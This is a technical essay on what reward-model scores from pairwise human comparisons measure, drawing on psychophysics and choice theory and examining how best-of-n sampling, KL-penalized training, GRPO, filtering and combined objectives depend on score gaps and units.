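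Most preference data compare responses that a model wrote separately, so near-copies are uncommon unless a developer deliberately adds them. To correct the biases they had found, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Pairs like these teach a reward model which version is better but not how much better, because their labels never vary.

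### Fechner, Luce and their critics

Psychologists argued about the same assumption long before reward models. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed measuring the strength of a sensation in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can reliably detect. Someone who can barely distinguish 102 grams from 100 needs about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Fechner counted each of these steps as an equal unit of sensation, which implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

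Fechner's critics accepted the measurements but rejected the unit. Johannes von Kries argued in the 1880s that two steps can be equally hard to detect without being equally large as sensations, and that calling them equal was only a convention. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers directly to how loud a sound seemed, and found that a tenfold increase in sound energy roughly doubled the reported loudness at both low and high levels. Under Fechner's law, each tenfold increase should have added the same amount. Other psychologists then questioned whether people's numbers were proportional to their sensations.

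Like Fechner's units, a score gap measures how reliably raters can tell which response is better. Psychologists who later scaled handwriting and school essays by comparison followed the rule that differences are equal if people notice them equally often, unless they notice them always or never. A typo falls under the exception, because nearly everyone who compares a response with and without the typo notices it.

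Economists and psychologists raised a related objection to theories of choice. In 1960 Gerard Debreu used an example about records to challenge Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. A person chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time and is indifferent between two recordings of the symphony. Luce's axiom implies that, offered all three records, the person picks Debussy only 3/7 of the time (43%). But a second recording gives them no new reason to want Beethoven. Blavatskyy (2023) describes the better-known version, in which adding a red bus to a choice between a car and a blue bus should take passengers from the blue bus and none from the car.

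Debreu's example concerns choices among three options, so it does not directly refute a model of pairwise choices. Amos Tversky discussed a pairwise version in 1972. A person who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will always take Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but adding the dollar does not settle the choice between Paris and Rome. The typo example has the same structure.

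Tversky's own theory, elimination by aspects, accounts for this case. A person picks an aspect, such as price or brevity, with probability proportional to its importance, and rejects any option that lacks it. Aspects that both options share don't affect the choice. Suppose X has a typo and Y doesn't, and correct spelling has a weight of 0.05. X's advantages over Y have a total weight of 3, and Y's other advantages over X have a weight of 2. X then beats Y 3/5.05 of the time, or 59.4%. Correcting the typo raises this to 3/5, or 60%. But the corrected X always beats the original, because they differ only in spelling.

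### Importance across prompts

Even if score gaps measured differences in quality on each prompt, they would be comparable across prompts only if the unit were the same on all of them. The unit is the scale of the raters' noise. If that scale is four times as large for legal questions as for recipes, reinforcement learning gives an improvement in a legal answer only a quarter of the weight it gives an equal improvement in a recipe.

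If raters make no random errors, their choices contain no information about how much each choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem is based on this. In one of their examples, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, and a second model avoids a medical error worth 100 on a third, but the first model wins two of the three comparisons.

One experiment tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization to check whether training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from mislabelled pairs or overfitting, so 27% is probably too high an estimate of how often such trade-offs occur.

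To measure importance, they collected more than 25,000 statements of willingness to pay from five labelers, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. The researchers then trained the difference between two rewards to match the stated payment w, using squared error in place of the logistic loss:

loss = ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w )²

The amounts look sensible in the published examples. One labeler's rescaled payment was 6.34 when the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 when both responses explained the term "nuclear family" but one was more formal and informative.

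A model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information about strength of preference that choices lack. But the test favours the payment-trained model, which was trained to minimise the same error on the same kind of data. If a model's score gaps had the same spread as the payments and a correlation of 0.2 with them, multiplying the gaps by 0.2 would cut the squared error by 40% without adding any information. A fairer test would first rescale the choice-trained model's gaps to fit the payments as well as possible.

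They also argue against Bradley–Terry because payments do not follow a logistic distribution. This objection is weak, because the model assumes that errors in judging a pair have a logistic distribution and makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

Their best evidence is still the experiment with models that differed on three prompts, where payments did better than choices, by 90% to 83%. But the same people supplied both the payments and the overall judgements, and with only three prompts they could have reached those judgements by adding up their own payments.

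Full-scale training produced more modest results. On held-out pairs, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the model trained on choices 51.1%, both barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-trained model did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. One would expect this pattern if payments shift effort from small improvements to large ones.

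### Objections to stated payments

The labelers only stated what they would pay, and people tend to overstate hypothetical payments, although Whitfill and Slocum cite a review in which stated and real payments were not very different. If labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the ranking of policies would not change. It could change if the exaggeration varied, for instance if labelers overstated what they would pay to avoid a shocking response but not a subtly wrong one.

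A dollar also means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth. But dividing this way also removes real differences in how much people care, and it treats a labeler who happened to see only trivial pairs as if those pairs were as important as everyone else's.

Stated payments can also be insensitive to scale. In surveys about environmental protection, people have offered similar amounts to save 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds. A labeler might likewise name similar sums for preventing a rash and preventing a death, which would make payments less useful for distinguishing large differences from small ones, where they should help most.

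Payments also reflect any error the labelers share. Someone who does not notice that medical advice is dangerous will offer little to correct it, and someone who enjoys flattery may pay for it. Labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small test set, so the payments were not unusually consistent. Labelers reported that stating a payment added only 6–10% to the time each comparison took. Stated payments are therefore a promising source of information about importance, particularly across prompts, but hypothetical payments from five people do not provide a validated scale.

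### When winning more often means being better by more

The best argument for reading the score as a measure of quality is that these examples are extreme. If raters make errors of similar size on every pair, the log-odds are proportional to the difference in utility, so how often a response wins indicates how much better it is.

The errors need only be roughly similar for score gaps to distinguish large differences in quality from small ones. If the noise scale varies by at most a factor of two between pairs, and one gap is four times another, then the true difference for the first pair is between two and eight times that for the second. This defence is most plausible when raters compare separately written answers to one prompt, all of roughly the same length and difficulty. It is least plausible when they compare near-copies, or when a developer compares gaps between answers to a recipe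 request with gaps between answers to a legal question.

Xing's study of tilted bars supports the defence in a setting where the true differences were known. Pooled over 25 participants, choices followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per step of difference, or about 76% correct at one step, 91% at two and 97% at three. But participants answered the same kind of question in every trial, so their errors were probably more uniform than errors in judging text. Sensitivity also varied sixfold between participants, which would distort the score gaps if some people judged mostly one kind of pair.

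### Response times as a second measure

The same participants answered faster when the difference was larger, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Xing calculates that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The better bar was equally likely to be on either side, so one choice looks the same whether the difference is large or small. The response time from one trial carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice but still very little.

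Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, turned this idea into a training method. Some people read faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one rater. It then trains the reward model to give wider gaps to the pairs that the rater judged faster. Let d₁ be the gap between the chosen and rejected responses on the faster of two choices, and d₂ the gap on the slower one. Training maximises the logarithm of

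[ e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) ] × [ e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1) ]

The product is 0.49 if the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, but 0.22 if the gaps are swapped. If the group has only one choice, the product has a single factor, e^d / (e^d + 1). This equals σ(d), so the method reduces to the ordinary pairwise logistic loss.

In simulations, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so the times were useful. But when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, the method performed poorly. They suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured the relationship between response time and strength of preference. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could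 easily be chance.

Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better. Training the model to give wider score gaps to pairs with more agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs. This is good evidence that single labels leave out useful information about the preference probability. The gains are not evidence that the probability measures importance, since annotators would agree about a typo as readily as about dangerous advice. Response times probably have the same limitation, because an obvious typo is quick to judge.

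## What each use of the score requires

Developers use scores to choose between responses, train policies, filter data and combine objectives. These uses depend on different properties of the scores, so a score that fails as a measure of quality can still be good enough for a particular use.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n sampling. If the language model writes A half the time and B half the time, the best of four responses is A 94% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer A.

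Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that the response with the higher true reward always gets the higher score. They compare this with ordinary classification, where developers accept overconfident networks because they only need the predicted class to be right. The pairwise logistic loss goes beyond order consistency by also training the model to match the preference probability.

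Their theorem guarantees that a model orders most pairs correctly if it matches enough of the labels. For the guarantee to be better than chance, the model must match at least 98.4% of the labels, which is impossible with labels as noisy as InstructGPT's. Even without the theorem, if most labels on every pair favour the better response, the scores that match the most labels also put every pair in the right order, provided the network can produce those scores.

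If the developer only needs to rank responses, a simpler method can be used. Sun and colleagues split each pair and train an ordinary classifier, with the chosen response as a positive example and the rejected one as a negative example. The classifier predicts from a single response whether it was chosen, and the log-odds of that prediction are the score. If one response is preferred to the other 90% of the time, the classifier would ideally score them 2.20 and −2.20. The order is right, but the gap of 4.39 is twice the log-odds of the preference. The order can also be wrong if good responses mostly faced strong opponents, because the classifier's input doesn't include the opponent.

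Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two data sets, four amounts of data and six rates of label error, from 5% to 38%. Existing reward models provided the labels and also evaluated the results. Each trained model picked the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

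The runs also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the same-prompt responses were close in quality. However, the simulation treated both kinds of comparison as equally easy for the rater, a doubtful assumption also used in the researchers' proof.

This is good evidence for using the classifier in best-of-n sampling when labels are noisy. But the researchers tested order consistency only on best-of-n sampling, the one use for which the correct order is certainly enough. They left out reinforcement learning because running it thousands of times would have taken too much compute, so we can conclude little about it from their results.

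### Training a policy with a penalty

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the goal for a single prompt is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one, and β sets its weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero:

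r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. The best policy is therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

For two responses with a score gap of d, the constant cancels, and the policy's odds of producing A rather than B are the starting odds times e^(d/β). If d equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, then e^d is the raters' odds, and

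policy's odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The table gives the probability of A under the best policy when the starting policy produces A and B equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 90–10 split, but with β = 0.1, it produces B only about once in 3.5 billion responses. The score gap measures how much the raters agree, and β determines how strongly the policy favors the response they prefer.

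Developers normally choose a β far below 1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 and 0.01 for reinforcement learning, and *ARMOR* (2026) treats β = 1 as a stress test. Values of β from different projects are comparable only if the rewards have the same unit. Real policies are less extreme than the formula predicts, because developers usually stop training long before the optimum.

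Almost always producing A is sensible if the 10% of raters who chose B made a mistake. If they wanted something different, the policy almost never gives it to them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even β = 1 matches the raters' split only if the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. If the starting policy writes B nine times as often as A, the trained policy would write each equally often, although 90% of raters prefer A. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, two responses to the same prompt usually had very unequal starting probabilities.

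Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the best policy proportional to e^r regardless of the starting policy. But almost all possible strings of text are meaningless, and a small model trained this way wrote gibberish. A modified version kept the usual penalty for text that the starting model would rarely write. It reduced the KL divergence between the Llama model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

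A developer who finds β by trial and error doesn't need to know the unit of the score, since halving every gap between scores has the same effect as doubling β. But the gaps must have the right relative sizes. Random label flips shrink wide gaps by a larger proportion than narrow ones, so no single value of β can correct for them.

Gaps between scores also affect how quickly the policy learns. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average, so it changes the policy slowly when the responses the policy tends to write all score nearly the same. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to gain a given amount of reward, and this bound grows tenfold when the variance of the scores falls by a factor of 1,000.

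In one experiment, researchers used an existing reward model as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order, then compared the result with ordinary reward models after putting all of them on the same overall scale. The compressed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on models that ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Correct order is therefore not enough for training a policy. It still affects where training ends up, because an inaccurate reward model can start to lower the true reward if training runs long enough.

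### Several prompts, thresholds and sums

Giving up some score on one prompt to gain more on another requires both scores to be in the same unit. In the earlier example, where raters' noise was four times as large for legal questions as for recipes, the same difference in quality produces a score gap of 2.20 for recipes but 0.55 for legal answers. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy picks the better recipe 99% of the time but the better legal answer only 75%.

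Some training algorithms change the score's unit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless because it removes a constant that the labels never determined. The division gives every prompt its own unit, so two responses that score 0.1 apart on one prompt influence the policy as much as two that score 4 apart on another. A developer who uses GRPO is in effect treating all prompts as about equally important.

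To keep only acceptable responses as training data, a developer needs a score threshold that represents the same standard for every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't provide one. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored RewardBench responses from −33.50 to 2.65, and no number in that range marks an acceptable answer. The paper concludes that Bradley–Terry scores can filter responses only by how they compare with one another, for example by keeping the best of ten responses to each prompt.

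When developers add the scores of two reward models, the arbitrary constants cancel between responses to the same prompt, but the units can still differ because each model's unit depends on how consistent its raters were. If response A scores 2 higher than response B on helpfulness and 1.5 lower on harmlessness, A has the higher total. If the harmlessness raters had been twice as consistent, A would score 3 lower on harmlessness and B would have the higher total, even though neither response has changed.

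Adding scores for different criteria can mislead even when their units match. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares a response that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both criteria with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Both responses have total log-odds of 4.39. In the sum, a rise from 90% to 99% on one criterion therefore offsets a fall from 90% to 45% on the other, which few developers would accept.

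*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging a Bradley–Terry score with the output of a separate model trained on ratings did worse at best-of-n sampling than the Bradley–Terry score alone. The researchers attribute this to the weaker rating model, though a mismatch of units between the two scores could also have contributed. Training both outputs on one shared network worked better, and the Bradley–Terry output alone then did about as well as the average of the two.

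### Objectives that give the score another meaning

Developers can also change the training objective so that the score has the property they need.

**Stated strength of preference.** Many data sets record whether a rater found a response slightly better, better or much better. A margin loss turns these answers into a number m of 1, 2 or 3 and subtracts it from the gap:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

With these margins, the score gap that minimizes the loss is no longer the log-odds. For a pair that splits raters 90–10, it is 3.10 if every rater calls their choice slightly better and 5.08 if every rater calls it much better, compared with 2.20 under the ordinary loss. The gap reflects both how much raters agree and how strong they say their preferences are, and the relative weight of the two depends on the margin values chosen (1, 2 and 3).

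*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, m, so a preference with m = 3 counts as three labels. If 60% of raters call A slightly better (m = 1) and 40% call B much better (m = 3), training with the scaled loss scores B 0.69 higher, whereas ordinary training scores A 0.41 higher. However, the paper merges each pair's votes into one overall preference before training, so strength could change how much a pair counted relative to other pairs, but not which response was preferred.

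**Ratings.** A regression model learns to predict the rating that people gave a single response by minimising squared error. Its score estimates an average rating, so it has the same zero and unit on every prompt, as far as raters use the scale consistently. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared this approach with Bradley–Terry training, using the same prompts and responses and starting every model from Llama 3.1 70B. Annotators rated each response and then stated a preference.

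| Reward model | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance could easily produce the 0.3 difference between regression and the scaled loss. The benchmark tests only whether a model picks the right response. It can't show which model has the better score gaps, unit or zero point, which are the main reasons to prefer one objective to another. Comparisons captured finer distinctions than ratings did. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one 45.5% of the time. This may explain why combining ratings and comparisons worked best.

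**Ordinal ratings.** *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model to output a probability for each of several ratings. The predicted preference for A over B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Pairwise labels alone don't tie the ratings to absolute quality, because the loss pushes the chosen response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are excellent. The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad, which steer each response towards one part of the scale.

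With these labels, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9, so the anchor barely reduced ranking performance. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 68.6, but it started from a different language model, so the difference may have little to do with the objective.

**The chance of beating a reference.** Wang, Nagpal and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and transform its score before reinforcement learning:

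new score = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, reference) )

This is the log of the predicted probability that a rater prefers the response over a reference answer. For helpfulness, the researchers set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses.

The transformation limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. With β = 1, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's weight in the best policy by 10 under the original score and by 1.01 under the new one. With β = 0.01, the factor of 1.01 becomes 2.5, so the limit is weaker at the values developers use. The transformation also makes the sum of the new scores equal the log-probability of beating the reference on both criteria, if judgements on the two are independent. In the earlier example, the probability of beating the reference on both is 81%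 for the balanced response and 45% for the lopsided one.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses the probability as the reward. The average reward is then the policy's predicted win rate against the reference responses. This puts all prompts on one scale, but a win on a trivial question counts as much as a win on a medical one.

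In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B was trained with several versions of the same scores, and a language model judged its responses against those of the starting model, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Log-probability of beating the reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating the reference | 70.8% |

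Training on the original scores badly damaged the model, and using the probability instead prevented this. But simple rescaling worked almost as well. At any given moment, rescaling changes only the zero and the unit of the score, much like a larger β, so most of the benefit may have come from the smaller unit. In further tests, the probability helped most with models whose training otherwise collapsed. It made little difference to Qwen3-4B, had a smaller effect under GRPO, and hardly improved the best policy reached during training.

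The table lists the weakest property that each use needs, and what could supply it where same-prompt comparisons don't.

| Use of the score | Weakest property needed | Do same-prompt comparisons supply it? | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | Correct order | Yes, if most labels on each pair favour the better response | A classifier trained on single responses |
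| Training a policy on one prompt with a KL penalty | Gaps of the right relative size, and a known unit if β is to have a fixed meaning | Yes, if log-odds are the right measure of the gaps | Tuning β corrects the unit but not the relative sizes |
| Trading one prompt against another | The same unit on every prompt | Only if raters are equally consistent on every prompt | Ratings or stated payments |
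| Filtering by a threshold | A point on the scale that means the same on every prompt | No | Ratings, quality labels or a reference answer of known standard |
| Adding two reward models | Units that are comparable between the models | Only if both sets of raters are equally consistent | Probabilities of beating a reference, or weights that the developer chooses |
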